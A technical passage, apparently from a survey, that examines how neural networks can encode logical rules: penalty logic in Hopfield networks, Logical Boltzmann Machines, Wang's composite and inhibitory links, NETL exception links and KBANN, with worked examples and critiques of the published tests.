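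Pinkas showed that the energy function of every Hopfield network corresponds to a set of sentences in penalty logic, and that every such set corresponds to an energy function. In this sense, even a Hopfield network with arbitrary weights encodes a rule base. But this doesn't make the network readable, because, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense caution, a proof that a translation exists does not necessarily provide a way to carry it out.

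The penalties allow a network to hold rules that conflict. Tran and d'Avila Garcez use a standard example about Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker. Those two facts each have a confidence of 1,000, while the rules that Republicans tend not to be pacifists and that Quakers tend to be each have a confidence of 10. In classical logic these sentences contradict each other once they are applied to Nixon, and a contradiction entails everything. In a Hopfield network, the neuron for "pacifist" receives −10 from "Republican" and +10 from "Quaker", which is a tie. If the builder raises the confidence in the rule about Quakers to 20, "pacifist" goes to 1. Wang's model has no link for the rule about Republicans, because its conclusion is negative, so the model's output would be that Nixon was a pacifist.

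All of this relies on the network reaching its lowest possible energy, which may not happen. Pinkas and Dechter, in *Improving Connectionist Energy Minimization*, point out that a symmetric network can get stuck in a local minimum, where any single change raises the energy even though a lower-energy state exists. In the worst case, the number of steps needed to reach even a local minimum grows exponentially with the size of the network.

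The chain from hair to warm-blooded shows how a network gets stuck. Suppose hair → mammal has confidence 2, mammal → warm-blooded has confidence 4, and a doubtful report that the animal is not warm-blooded has confidence 1. The "hair" neuron is fixed at 1.

| Mammal | Warm-blooded | What the state breaks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | hair → mammal | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | mammal → warm-blooded | 4 |
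| 0 | 1 | hair → mammal and the report | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | the report | 1 |

If both neurons start at 0, changing either one alone raises the penalty, so the network stays there and never reaches the best state. This happens because, while "warm-blooded" is 0, the backward inference (modus tollens) pushes "mammal" toward 0 more strongly than the evidence from the hair pushes it toward 1. A directed link can't cause this problem because activity never flows from a conclusion back to its condition.

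Pinkas and Dechter give a method that finds the best state when a network's links form no loops. Starting from the outermost neurons, each neuron computes the lowest penalty its branch can reach for each state of the next neuron inwards. In the example, the lowest penalty for the branch with "warm-blooded" is 1 if "mammal" is at 1, and 0 if "mammal" is at 0. Setting "mammal" to 1 therefore gives a total penalty of 1, while setting it to 0 gives 2 because it breaks the rule about hair. "Mammal" goes to 1, and "warm-blooded" follows. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the network. For networks with loops, Pinkas and Dechter prove that no method in which every neuron runs the same procedure can guarantee the best state.

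### Logical Boltzmann Machines

A network of symmetric links can't directly represent a rule with two conditions. The expression for breaking the rule A, B → D is ab(1 − d), or ab − abd. The last term multiplies three states, but a link joins only two neurons. The builder of a penalty-logic network therefore has to add neurons that don't represent any proposition in the rule base. Tran and d'Avila Garcez consider such networks complicated to construct and inefficient to train.

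Their alternative, the Logical Boltzmann Machine, is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a symmetric network with two layers and links only between the layers. The visible layer has one neuron for each proposition, and the neurons switch on and off at random, with probabilities that favour low energy. The builder first rewrites a formula as a list of alternatives, at most one of which can be true at a time. "If A then B" becomes "A and B, or not A". Each alternative then gets a hidden neuron:

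- The neuron for "A and B" has links of weight 1 to A and B and a bias of −1.5.
- The neuron for "not A" has a link of weight −1 to A and a bias of 0.5.

The first is the familiar AND neuron. Each hidden neuron has a total of 0.5 if its alternative is true and a negative total otherwise, so switching it on lowers the energy only when the alternative is true. The lowest energy is therefore −0.5 for the three assignments that satisfy the rule and 0 for the one that breaks it. If A is held at 1, the machine favours B = 1, and if B is held at 0, it favours A = 0. (IBM's LNN also reasons in both directions, but by a different method.)

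Tran and d'Avila Garcez prove that this construction works for every propositional formula. A rule with k conditions and a single conclusion needs only k + 1 hidden neurons, but the number can grow exponentially if the conclusion is a list of alternatives. For example, "a or b or c" splits into seven cases. The hidden neurons stand for combinations of facts, which Wang wanted to keep out of the neurons.

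To test the machine's reasoning, Tran and d'Avila Garcez used formulas that require all of M atoms and at least one of N others to be true. With M = 20 and N = 10, 1,023 of the roughly one billion assignments satisfy the formula. The machine found all of them after about 7.5 million random samples, or about 0.75% of the possibilities. This shows that the search works, but not that it can solve hard problems, because a person could list the answers to these formulas just by reading them.

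The search took about 25 seconds with N = 9 and 68 seconds with N = 10. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since each additional atom doubles the number of answers to collect, but the time more than doubled. In a preliminary comparison that Tran and colleagues reported in 2025, the approach could handle up to about 100 variables, far fewer than conventional SAT solvers can.

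## Composite and inhibitory links: holding several rules in one network

Useful rules often have more than one condition, and rules in the same network often share conditions. In 2017 Wang illustrated the difficulty with two rules:

- A, B → D: an animal with a long nose is an elephant.
- A, C → E: an animal with a long neck is a giraffe.

A stands for "animal", B for "long nose", C for "long neck", D for "elephant" and E for "giraffe".

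Storing these rules with only a positive link from each condition to its conclusion can cause errors. The four links would be A→D, B→D, A→E and C→E. If someone reports an animal with a long nose, A and B correctly activate D, but A also activates E through a link that belongs to the other rule. The network then concludes that the animal is both an elephant and a giraffe. Wang (2021) describes this as representing A, B → D, E instead of A, B → D.

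This problem occurs even with only the first rule, although Wang attributes it to the two rules disturbing each other. The link A→D by itself means "if it is an animal, it is an elephant", so a network built this way from the first rule alone would classify every animal as an elephant. The four links store four single-condition rules instead of the two original rules.

### Blocking a link and joining links

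Wang's model has two remedies. The first is the inhibitory link, which starts at a neuron and ends on an excitatory link. While the inhibitory link is active, the excitatory link can't activate the neuron at its end. The builder adds an inhibitory link from B to the link A→E to stop "animal" from activating "giraffe" when the animal has a long nose. Another inhibitory link, from C to A→D, stops "animal" from activating "elephant" when the animal has a long neck.

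The second remedy is the composite link, which joins several links so that they act only together. If the builder joins A→D and B→D, neither A nor B alone can activate D.

| Link | Ends on | Acts when |
|---|---|---|
| positive inhibitory link | an excitatory link | the neuron at its start is at 1 |
| negative inhibitory link | an excitatory link | the neuron at its start is at −1 |
| composite excitatory link | a neuron | all the excitatory links in it have their triggering states |
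| composite inhibitory link | an excitatory link | all the inhibitory links in it have their triggering states |

A composite link can combine positive and negative parts. The rule about ostriches uses one composite link with four positive parts, from "bird", "long neck", "long legs" and "black and white", and one negative part, from "flies".

Wang's inhibitory link blocks only one link into a neuron, and any other link can still activate that neuron. In the nets of McCulloch and Pitts, by contrast, one active inhibitory connection keeps a neuron from firing.

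### AND, OR, NOT and XOR

In 2017 Wang built the standard logic gates from these parts. With inputs A and B and output C, four of them look like this:

| Gate | Links | C goes to 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | one composite link made of two positive links | A and B are both at 1 |
| A OR B | two separate positive links | at least one input is at 1 |
| NOT A | one negative link | A is at −1 |
| A XOR B | two separate positive links, and an inhibitory link from each input to the other input's link | exactly one input is at 1 |

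The AND and OR gates have the same neurons and the same two arrows, and differ only in whether the builder has joined the arrows. A reader can see that difference if the drawing marks the join, whereas threshold neurons for AND and OR differ only in their bias. In the 2017 drawing of the animal network, Wang uses green and blue for positive and negative excitatory links and red and orange for positive and negative inhibitory links, but lists no colour for composite links.

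XOR is the only gate of the four that uses inhibition:

| A | B | Link A→C | Link B→C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B blocks it | A blocks it | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | acts | has no trigger | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | has no trigger | acts | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | has no trigger | has no trigger | 0 |

A single threshold neuron can't compute XOR, but this gate does so without a hidden neuron because an inhibitory link multiplies signals. Let a be 1 if A is at 1 and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for B. The link from A contributes a(1 − b), because B can switch it off, and the link from B contributes b(1 − a). The total is a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one input is true and 0 otherwise. A threshold neuron only adds its weighted inputs, so it can't produce the term ab.

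The gate gives the wrong output when an input is unknown. If A is at 1 and B is unknown, nothing blocks the link from A to C, so C goes to 1. But A XOR B is false if B turns out to be true, so C should have stayed undecided.

Composite links avoid this. XOR is equivalent to two rules, "A, not B → C" and "not A, B → C", and each rule uses one composite link with a positive and a negative part. C then goes to 1 only if one input is at 1 and the other is at −1. This version also needs no hidden neuron and uses four simple links, the same number as Wang's.

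### The two remedies on all eight cases

Wang shows that the inhibitory link gives the right answer for an animal with a long nose. Three conditions, each true or false, give eight combinations, and the published definitions are precise enough to work out the rest by hand.

The first version of the network has the four single links and the two inhibitory links, one from B to A→E and one from C to A→D. D goes to 1 if B is at 1, or if A is at 1 and C is not. E goes to 1 if C is at 1, or if A is at 1 and B is not. The second version has two composite links and no inhibitory links.

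| Neurons at 1 | What the rules entail | Single links with inhibition | Composite links |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| A | nothing | **D and E** | nothing |
| B | nothing | **D** | nothing |
| C | nothing | **E** | nothing |
| A, B | D | D | D |
| A, C | E | E | E |
| B, C | nothing | **D and E** | nothing |
| A, B, C | D and E | D and E | D and E |

The version with inhibition is wrong in the four cases in bold. It classifies an animal with no other reported features as both an elephant and a giraffe, and an aeroplane with a long nose as an elephant. The composite version is right in all eight cases.

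Inhibition works when all the conditions of some rule hold, because the extra condition blocks the stray link. When only some of a rule's conditions hold, the neuron needed to block the link is not at 1, so it can't block it.

Negative inhibitory links can partly fix this problem. The builder could let B block A→D when B is at −1, let A block B→D when A is at −1, and do the same for the second rule. With these four links, the network gives the correct result in all eight cases, but only if every absent feature is reported as false. If nobody mentions the nose or the neck, both neurons stay at 0 and "animal" still activates both conclusions. This would usually happen in medicine, where a patient's record leaves most possible symptoms unmentioned.

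With three overlapping rules, inhibition can also suppress correct conclusions. Imagine three drugs, each pair of which harms a different organ:

- drug 1, drug 2 → kidney damage
- drug 1, drug 3 → liver damage
- drug 2, drug 3 → heart damage

Drug 1 has a single link to "liver damage", which must be blocked when the patient takes only drugs 1 and 2. Among positive inhibitory links, only one from drug 2 can do this, since one from drug 1 would always block drug 1's own link. By the same reasoning for the other five links, each drug blocks both links to the conclusion that doesn't involve it. The network then gives the right warning for every pair. But if the patient takes all three drugs, drug 3 blocks both links to "kidney damage", drug 2 blocks both links to "liver damage" and drug 1 blocks both links to "heart damage". The network gives no warning, although the rules entail all three kinds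 of damage. Three composite links would give all three warnings.

Inhibition also takes many more links as the rule base grows. If ten rules share one condition, the other condition of each rule has to block nine links, which makes 90 inhibitory links. Ten composite links can represent the same rules, and an eleventh rule needs only one more, with no change to the others.

### How Wang uses the two remedies

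Wang uses both composite and inhibitory links. The 2021 paper stores four rules about bone disease, including the one about pain at night, as four composite links. With single links, being 30 would be enough for a diagnosis of the primary malignant type. Wang adds that if doctors find one of the rules to be wrong, the builder can remove its link without changing the other three.

However, the worked examples about animals rely on single links and inhibition, and they show the same errors as the table. In the 2021 paper, "mammal" has links to "beast" and "ungulate", and "predator" has a link to "beast" and blocks the link from "mammal" to "ungulate". For a mammal that is a predator, the network correctly activates "beast". But if the only input is "hair", it activates "mammal", which activates both "beast" and "ungulate", although the rules entail neither.

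An example that Wang gave in 2017 as a check on the network has a similar flaw. The input is "yellow" and "black stripes". "Yellow" has links to "leopard", "tiger" and "giraffe", and "black stripes" has links to "tiger" and "zebra". Each blocks the other's links to animals other than the tiger, so only "tiger" goes to 1. But the rule says that a *beast* that is yellow with black stripes is a tiger, and the input doesn't include "beast", so it describes a wasp equally well.

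In 2019 Wang used the production of sulphuric acid as an example. Pyrite and oxygen give iron oxide and sulphur dioxide, and sulphur dioxide and oxygen give sulphur trioxide. "Oxygen" therefore has links to all three products, and "pyrite" blocks the link to sulphur trioxide. If only oxygen is present, nothing blocks its links, so the network predicts iron oxide even though there is no source of iron.

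The construction program in the 2019 paper also creates single links and inhibitory links first, and makes a composite link only when it has no new single link to add. These examples may therefore not be just simplifications for a drawing.

### Reading an inhibitory link as "unless"

If B blocks the link from A to E, the wiring means "A gives E unless B". In 2019 Wang read it more strongly, as "pyrite and oxygen give no sulphur trioxide". But blocking a link only leaves the conclusion at 0, which means "unknown". Wang's reading would also make the rule base contradict itself, because in a furnace that contains pyrite, oxygen and sulphur dioxide, the second rule entails sulphur trioxide, while the inhibitory link would entail that there is none.

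"Unless" rules are non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can cancel their conclusions, as it can under the closed-world assumption. For example, the first version of the network concludes that any animal is a giraffe unless someone also reports a long nose.

Etherington (1983), in *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems*, describes such rules with default logic, a system that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default has three parts. For "A gives E unless B" it is written:

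A : E ∧ ¬B / E

This means that someone who believes A may conclude E if E and "not B" are both consistent with their other beliefs. Etherington's example is that elephants are grey unless they are albinos.

In these terms, the network with inhibition holds four rules:

- An animal is an elephant unless it has a long neck.
- Anything with a long nose is an elephant.
- An animal is a giraffe unless it has a long nose.
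- Anything with a long neck is a giraffe.

A careful reader of the wiring would write down this list and could not tell that the builder had started from two sensible rules. From the composite version, the reader can recover the original rules.

Sometimes, though, the builder wants a rule with an exception. In an example Etherington discusses, molluscs normally have shells, cephalopods (the group that includes squid and octopuses) are molluscs that normally don't, and nautiluses are cephalopods that do. Wang's model can represent this with a link from "mollusc" to "shell", an inhibitory link from "cephalopod" to that link, and a direct link from "nautilus" to "shell". For a mollusc of unknown type, "shell" goes to 1, and for a cephalopod it stays at 0. For a nautilus it goes to 1 because the inhibitory link blocks only the link from "mollusc".

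A composite link can't replace the inhibitory link here. The rule "mollusc, not a cephalopod → shell" requires "cephalopod" to be at −1, so the network couldn't infer that a mollusc has a shell until it was known not to be a cephalopod. Composite links therefore suit conditions that must hold jointly, and inhibitory links suit exceptions.

Inhibition can also fix the chain of an AND gate followed by a NOT gate, which fails because the AND gate's output never reaches −1. The builder adds a neuron that is always at 1, draws a positive link from it to the final output, and has the AND gate's output block that link. The final output then goes to 1 unless the AND gate outputs 1. This is another form of the closed-world assumption, since the network treats the AND as false when its inputs are unknown.

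For either use, the order in which facts arrive matters. An inhibitory link can stop a neuron from becoming active, but under Wang's definitions it cannot return an active neuron to rest. In the published examples, all the facts arrive together. If someone instead enters "animal" first, "giraffe" goes to 1 at once, and reporting a long nose later does not undo this. A program that takes in facts one at a time would have to clear and recompute all its conclusions after each new fact.

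Exceptions that form a loop cause a different problem. Etherington gives the example "A unless B, B unless C, C unless A". Believing A rules out C. Without C, B follows, and B rules out A. No choice of beliefs satisfies all three rules, and a network wired this way would have no stable state. Etherington could not find a natural situation with this pattern. He also shows that a network without loops always has at least one acceptable set of conclusions. A builder can check for loops by tracing the links.

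### Exception links in NETL

Links that end on other links are much older than Wang's model. Fahlman (1977), in *A System for Representing and Using Real-World Knowledge*, used them in NETL, a design for storing everyday knowledge in a network of simple processors that work in parallel. Its nodes stand for individuals, such as Clyde the elephant, and for types, such as "elephant". Clyde inherits whatever the network stores about elephants.

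One of Fahlman's examples is that elephants hate snakes, but the elephant Clyde doesn't. Every link in NETL has its own node, which represents the statement expressed by the link, so other links can attach to it. A "cancel" link from Clyde to the node for "elephants hate snakes" represents the exception.

The processors find answers by passing markers along the links. To find out whom Clyde hates, the system first marks Clyde and every type above Clyde. It then follows the cancel links that start at marked nodes and puts a second marker on the statements at their ends, so that the rest of the search ignores those statements. The system can also search in the other direction. When asked who hates a snake called Monty, it marks all the elephants except Clyde. Wang's one-way links don't support such backward searches.

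A cancel link in NETL removes only one statement of a fact. If the network also holds the same fact in another form, Clyde still inherits it, so Fahlman warns that the system should always check for such duplicates. The system searches for a remaining statement, cancels it, and repeats until it finds none. Wang's model needs the same check, because the builder has to block every link that leads to a conclusion to make sure that an exception prevents it.

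Fahlman also ran into the timing problem. A cancel link can't undo Clyde's membership in a class such as "herbivore", because the first markers have already crossed the link to that node and travelled on before the cancelling starts. NETL therefore has a second type of cancel link, which runs directly from Clyde to the "herbivore" node and closes it. Its marker always arrives first, because the others have to pass through at least one node on the way.

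Four years later, Fahlman, Touretzky and van Roggen (1981) wrote in *Cancellation in a Parallel Semantic Network* that some conceptually clean ways of handling exceptions could sacrifice much of a parallel network's speed, and proposed a revised scheme.

Etherington found a further weakness in NETL, which by then allowed exceptions to "is not" links but not to "is" links. Nobody could attach "unless it is a cephalopod" to the link from molluscs to shells, so a cephalopod had one path to "has a shell", through "mollusc", and a direct path to "has no shell". NETL used the shorter path. This rule gives the right answer for cephalopods, but in other networks it can produce conclusions that belong to no acceptable set of beliefs. It also makes the answer depend on how many intermediate nodes the builder included. Fahlman had remarked in 1977 that distances between nodes mean very little, because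 anyone can insert a node or add a shortcut.

Etherington doubted that a parallel network that only passes markers between neighbours could handle exceptions correctly in every case. In *Parallelism in Inheritance Hierarchies with Exceptions*, Cottrell (1985) responded to a version of this argument by Etherington and Reiter with a different parallel design and simulated it on their examples. The design appears to avoid the objections to NETL.

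Etherington's own solution gives up some of the parallelism. The system sorts the nodes into levels by how many exceptions they depend on, and works through one level at a time. Before each step, it disables the links whose exceptions the previous step has established. This works for any network that meets Etherington's condition on loops, and it would also suit Wang's model. In the mollusc example, it would determine whether the animal is a cephalopod before the link from "mollusc" to "shell" could act.

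## Building the network from events and testing its recall

The examples so far assume that someone draws the links by hand. Wang's model also has a program that adds them as data arrive, which Wang (2016), in *Automatical Knowledge Representation of Logical Relations by Dynamical Neural Network*, set out in detail. The program reads pairs of events, such as a patient's symptoms and then the diagnosis. For each pair, it goes through four stages:

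1. It sets the neurons for the first event to 1 or −1, and creates any that don't exist yet.
2. It follows the links from these active neurons and lists the things they lead to. This list is the prediction.
3. It reads the second event, which shows what actually followed.
4. It compares the prediction with the outcome and adjusts the links.

The adjustment depends on whether the network predicted a thing and whether it happened:

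| Predicted | Happened | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | weakens the active excitatory links to it and strengthens the inhibitory links that blocked them |
| no | yes | adds an excitatory link to it from each active neuron that lacks one, or a composite link from all of them if none lacks one |
| yes | no | adds inhibitory links from the other active neurons to each link behind the wrong prediction, or a composite inhibitory link if it can add no single one |
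| yes | yes | strengthens the excitatory links to it and weakens any active inhibitory links on them |

The prediction algorithm makes one pass over the active neurons, so it performs only one step of reasoning. To get from "hair" through "mammal" to "beast", someone has to enter the first prediction as a new event.

### From pyrite to sulphuric acid

The sulphuric acid example that Wang gave in 2019 shows the program at work. After the two reactions already described, a third combines sulphur trioxide with water to give sulphuric acid. Starting from an empty network, the program proceeds like this:

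| First event | Prediction | What follows | New neurons | New links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyrite, oxygen | nothing | iron oxide, sulphur dioxide | all four | from pyrite and from oxygen to each product (four links) |
| sulphur dioxide, oxygen | iron oxide, sulphur dioxide | sulphur trioxide | sulphur trioxide | from sulphur dioxide and from oxygen to sulphur trioxide; inhibitory links from sulphur dioxide to oxygen's two older links |
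| pyrite, oxygen (again) | iron oxide, sulphur dioxide, sulphur trioxide | iron oxide, sulphur dioxide | none | an inhibitory link from pyrite to the link from oxygen to sulphur trioxide |
| sulphur trioxide, water | nothing | sulphuric acid | water, sulphuric acid | from sulphur trioxide and from water to sulphuric acid |

Wang describes the inhibitory link from pyrite in full, but says only that the same principle applies to the second reaction. The two inhibitory links from sulphur dioxide come from the published algorithm.

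The third row shows a weakness of this way of learning. The network predicted the products of burning pyrite correctly until it learned the second reaction, which linked oxygen to sulphur trioxide. It then also predicted sulphur trioxide from pyrite and oxygen. A second burning of pyrite corrected the mistake, which would otherwise have stayed in the network.

The finished network has seven neurons, eight excitatory links and three inhibitory links. Four composite links, one for each product, could hold the same reactions.

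The same interference can arise when someone merges two finished networks. Wang combined a network about mammals with one about birds, and the result needed more links than the two had in total. "Long neck" and "long legs", for example, are conditions for both giraffes and ostriches. Wang suggests that merging would be useful if different hospitals had built networks for different diseases of the same organ. But someone would have to find the conflicts, probably by replaying the records behind both networks.

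### How the program arrives at a composite link

The program does eventually create composite links, although it tries single ones first. Suppose two drugs damage the kidneys only in patients who take both, and each patient's record lists only the drugs taken. Tracing the algorithm by hand gives the following:

- Patient 1 takes both drugs and suffers damage. The program adds a single link from each drug to "kidney damage".
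- Patient 2 takes only drug 1 and suffers none, so the prediction of damage is wrong. No other active neuron is available to block the link, and the program therefore adds an inhibitory link from "drug 1" to drug 1's own link.
- Patient 3 takes only drug 2 and suffers none. The program does the same for drug 2.
- Patient 4 takes both and suffers damage. The inhibitory links now block both single links, so the network fails to predict it. The program has no single link left to add and creates a composite link from both drugs.

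The composite link represents the right rule, but the network still contains the two single links, each with an inhibitory link from its own starting neuron. One of these pairs literally means "drug 1 causes kidney damage unless the patient takes drug 1", which can never apply. Anyone reading the wiring has to recognise these leftover pairs and ignore them.

### Link weights as frequencies

Each link in the grown network also has a weight, which the program calculates from two counters. For a positive link from A to B, one counter records how often A was true, and the other records how often B followed on those occasions:

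weight = (times B followed A) / (times A was true) ≈ P(B | A)

P(B | A) is the conditional probability of B given A. For an inhibitory link, the program calculates the share of occasions on which the conclusion did not follow, out of those when both the link's starting neuron and the excitatory link it blocks were active.

Wang introduced the weights for situations with incomplete information, such as when a patient has a high temperature, which is a symptom of many diseases. If ten of 100 patients have a fever and three of those ten have flu, the link from "fever" to "flu" has a weight of 3/10, or 0.3. The material conditional "if fever, then flu" is true of 93 of the 100 patients, because it is true of the three with both and of all 90 without a fever. The weight measures how often flu accompanies fever, which is more useful to a doctor than the share of patients for whom the conditional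 is true.

A reader can't treat a weighted link as a strict implication. If the weight is below 1, the program has counted at least one exception, so the strict rule is false. A weight of 1 means that the program has counted no exceptions so far, but only the counters show whether it has counted one case or a thousand.

Strict rules can also be chained, but chaining conditional probabilities may lead to a wrong conclusion. If every penguin in the records is a bird and nine out of ten birds fly, the link from "penguin" to "bird" has a weight of 1 and the link from "bird" to "flies" has a weight of 0.9, but it doesn't follow that penguins probably fly.

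The weights are imperfect even as estimates of frequency. A link's counters omit anything that happened before the program created the link. In the sulphuric acid example, oxygen is present in the first three events and sulphur trioxide follows once, so the true frequency is 1/3. But the link from oxygen to sulphur trioxide dates only from the second event, so its counters give 1/2. Replaying records also distorts the weights, because a patient whose record the program has to learn five times counts as five patients.

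Wang describes a higher weight as a stronger effect, but the printed prediction algorithm doesn't use the weights of excitatory links. It includes a link's conclusion in the prediction if

1 − (largest weight among the active inhibitory links on it) > T,

where T is a threshold above 0.5. With nothing to block it, a link of weight 0.3 produces the same prediction as a link of weight 1, and so a fever alone would lead to a prediction of every disease that has ever followed one.

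Inhibitory weights can undo a rule that the network has learned correctly. After patient 4 in the drug example, the inhibitory link from "drug 1" has a weight of 1/2, based on one patient without damage and one with it. If T is 0.6, the link still blocks, because 1 − 0.5 is below 0.6. If five more patients take both drugs and suffer damage, the weight falls to 1/7. Since 1 − 1/7 is about 0.86, drug 1's single link acts again, and the network predicts kidney damage for a patient who takes only drug 1. This might be a sensible guess if nobody knows what else the patient takes, but the rule doesn't entail it. The composite link, which holds the rule, is unchanged.

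### The recall tests

Wang tested the program on four public datasets. Each record became a rule with its attributes as the conditions, and the program entered the records one at a time. After each new record, it checked whether the network still gave the right answer for all the earlier records. If not, it relearned them until every answer was right or it reached a step limit. Wang compares this to regression testing, in which software engineers repeat old tests after each change to a program. The procedure addresses the problem in the pyrite example, where learning one reaction spoiled another.

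| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Answer to recall | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | 20, 40 and 60 | 10, 15 and 20 | name of the animal | all |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 699 | scores from 1 to 10 | benign or malignant | all |
| Mushroom | 25, 50 and 75 | 10, 15 and 20 | edible or not | all |
| SPECT Heart (heart scans) | not stated | not stated | normal or abnormal | all |

The first two datasets appear in the 2016 and 2019 papers, and the other two in the 2021 paper. The 2017 paper has no recall test. Instead, Wang suggests checking the animal network by hand using common sense, but a reader who does this may overlook a missing condition, as in the tiger example.

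The recall tests show that the program can store these records without later ones erasing earlier ones, which was not certain given how easily its links interfere. However, a program that looked up the matching record in a list would also get every answer right, provided that no two records with the same attributes had different answers.

Every question in these tests repeats a complete record, so the tests also would not reveal errors on partial descriptions, like those in the eight-case test of the elephant and giraffe rules.

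Wang removed the records with "indecisive" conclusions from the SPECT Heart data without explaining the term. If it means records with the same features but different diagnoses, no set of strict rules could have recalled them all. Such records would also have been a good test of the probabilistic weights, which the 2021 paper leaves aside.

Wang also tried an ordinary numeric network on the Zoo data in Matlab and reports that it could not recall all the animals. Wang doesn't say how many hidden neurons it had or how many animals it got right, and concedes that the number of hidden neurons may have been the cause. A numeric network with enough hidden neurons can memorise 60 different records, so this comparison is weak evidence for Wang's conclusion that the logical model represents logical relations better.

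### Unseen records, readers and scale

None of these papers describes a test on records that the program had not already stored. For Zoo, such a test would need a different question, because each record has its own animal name and the network can't produce a name it hasn't stored. But Wang could have built a network from 50 of the 75 mushroom records and tested it on the other 25. That test would be closer to Wang's own example of a use, picking mushrooms, where a mushroom may not exactly match any stored record.

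How well the network would classify new mushrooms probably depends on which links it uses. When there are only two possible answers, most attributes soon have links to both, and the program then uses composite links that copy whole records. A composite link with 20 conditions does nothing if a new mushroom differs in even one, so the answer then depends on the single links and whatever inhibition has accumulated around them. The papers report only whether the answers were right, not which links produced them.

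They don't report the number of links either, but the algorithm allows a rough estimate. If each of the 20 attributes in the largest Zoo test activates one neuron, every new animal adds 20 single links, or 1,200 for 60 animals. Wrong predictions also add inhibitory links. If the network wrongly predicts an animal that shares ten attribute values with the right one, ten links cause the error, and each can receive inhibitory links from up to 19 other active neurons, for a total of up to 190. By comparison, 60 composite links, one per animal, could hold the same records.

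This may be why the networks for the test data don't appear in the papers. Wang explains that the drawings are complex and take up too much space. The only large drawing shows the animal network, which has 14 rules, so the evidence that the structure is readable comes from a much smaller rule base than the evidence that it can store data.

The 2021 paper describes the experiment as reading the stored relations back out of the network. Wang means that when the program enters the attributes of a stored record, the network gives the right conclusion. No person reads a rule from the wiring in this test, and a numeric network that had memorised the same records would also pass it. To test readability, an experimenter would have to show people the links without the rules, ask them to write the rules down, and count the mistakes. Wang's papers contain no such study. Their largest test has 699 records.

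## Neurons that stand for AND and OR

In Wang's model, the links perform all the logical operations. Most designers of rule-based networks instead represent AND and OR with neurons. Their networks can then use ordinary weighted links, which standard training methods can adjust, and some can also reason backwards from a conclusion to its conditions.

### From rules to weights

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the best-known early design, a program called KBANN. It translates a rule base into a network and then trains the network on examples. The rules have to be propositional and free of loops. Each fact gets a neuron, with links from a rule's conditions to its conclusion. Each neuron works like a threshold neuron, except that it turns its total t into an output between 0 and 1:

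output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A total well above zero gives an output near 1, and a total well below zero gives an output near 0. The weights and biases depend on a single number, ω, which Towell and Shavlik usually set to 4 because that worked well in practice:

- If all the conditions must hold, each positive condition gets a link of weight ω and each negated condition a link of weight −ω. With P positive conditions, the conclusion's bias is −(P − ½)ω.
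- If any one condition is enough, each gets a link of weight ω, and the conclusion's bias is −ω/2.

For the rule mammal, predator → beast, both links have a weight of 4 and "beast" has a bias of −6. "Mammal", which follows from either hair or milk, also has two links of weight 4 but a bias of −2.

| Conditions that are true | Total at "beast" (AND) | Output | Total at "mammal" (OR) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
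| none | −6 | 0.00 | −2 | 0.12 |
| one | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| both | 2 | 0.88 | 6 | 1.00 |

These outputs only approximate true and false, and the errors can add up. Suppose five rules lead to the same conclusion and each is one condition short. Their five neurons each output 0.12 instead of 0, so the OR neuron's total is 5 × 0.12 × 4 − 2, or about 0.4. Its output is about 0.6, which is closer to true than to false, even though no rule applies. A larger ω would prevent this, but it would also push the untrained network's outputs closer to 0 or 1. Standard backpropagation changes very little in a network with such outputs, even when they are wrong.

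A conclusion with several multi-condition rules needs extra neurons. Suppose Y follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, and also from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If Y were a single threshold neuron that fires when its weighted input reaches θ, each rule's weights would have to add up to at least θ, so all seven would add up to at least 2θ. If the seven conditions are split into {1, 2, 4, 5} and {3, 6, 7}, neither group contains a complete rule, but the weights of at least one group must add up to θ or more, so that group would wrongly activate Y. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own neuron and makes Y the OR of those neurons. Every neuron above the inputs computes an AND or an OR, and all except these added ones also stand for a fact.

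### How training blurs the rules

Before training, KBANN adds inputs that are not in the rules but that an expert considers relevant. It also adds links of weight zero between all neurons in neighbouring levels, and then adds a small random number to every weight and bias. Backpropagation can change any of these numbers, and the standard method doesn't ensure that an AND neuron remains one. If training raised the "beast" neuron's weight for "predator" from 4 to 7, a predator that is not a mammal would give a total of 7 − 6 = 1 and an output of 0.73. The network would then implement the rule predator → beast, although its diagram would look the same.

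Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. They had 53 promoters, 53 other sequences and a set of rules from the biological literature that recognised none of the promoters. After training on 80 examples, KBANN misclassified 7.5% of new sequences. With only a few training examples, its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary network. On a second DNA task with far more data, the ordinary network's final error rate was two percentage points lower than KBANN's. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN from finding a very different solution.

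They also deliberately damaged the promoter rules. The trained network still beat an ordinary one after they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones, but not after they negated 30% of the conditions. Good results after training are therefore weak evidence that the original rules were right, or that the network still encodes them.

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, a separate paper by Towell and Shavlik, examined what their trained networks had learned. The promoter network, which had about 3,000 links, had learned to disregard much of the original rules and to accept partial matches where those rules had required every letter of a DNA pattern to match. Many of the rules Towell and Shavlik extracted were weighted sums, with coefficients such as 4.0, 1.5 and −1.5 and a threshold of 10.

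One of their illustrations shows how such a neuron can end up between AND and OR. Three links, from A, C and F, have weights of about 6.1, four others have weights of about 1.1, and the weighted sum has to exceed 10.9. One heavy link plus all four light ones gives only 10.5, while two heavy links alone give 12.2. The light links therefore never matter, and the neuron computes "at least two of A, C and F", which a reader can work out only from the numbers.

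Their extraction method assumes that training does not shift a neuron's meaning much, because it reuses the labels from the original rules. Towell and Shavlik report that this held in the networks they examined. They had also tried adding a penalty for leaving the original rules to the error that training minimises:

penalty = λ Σ (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

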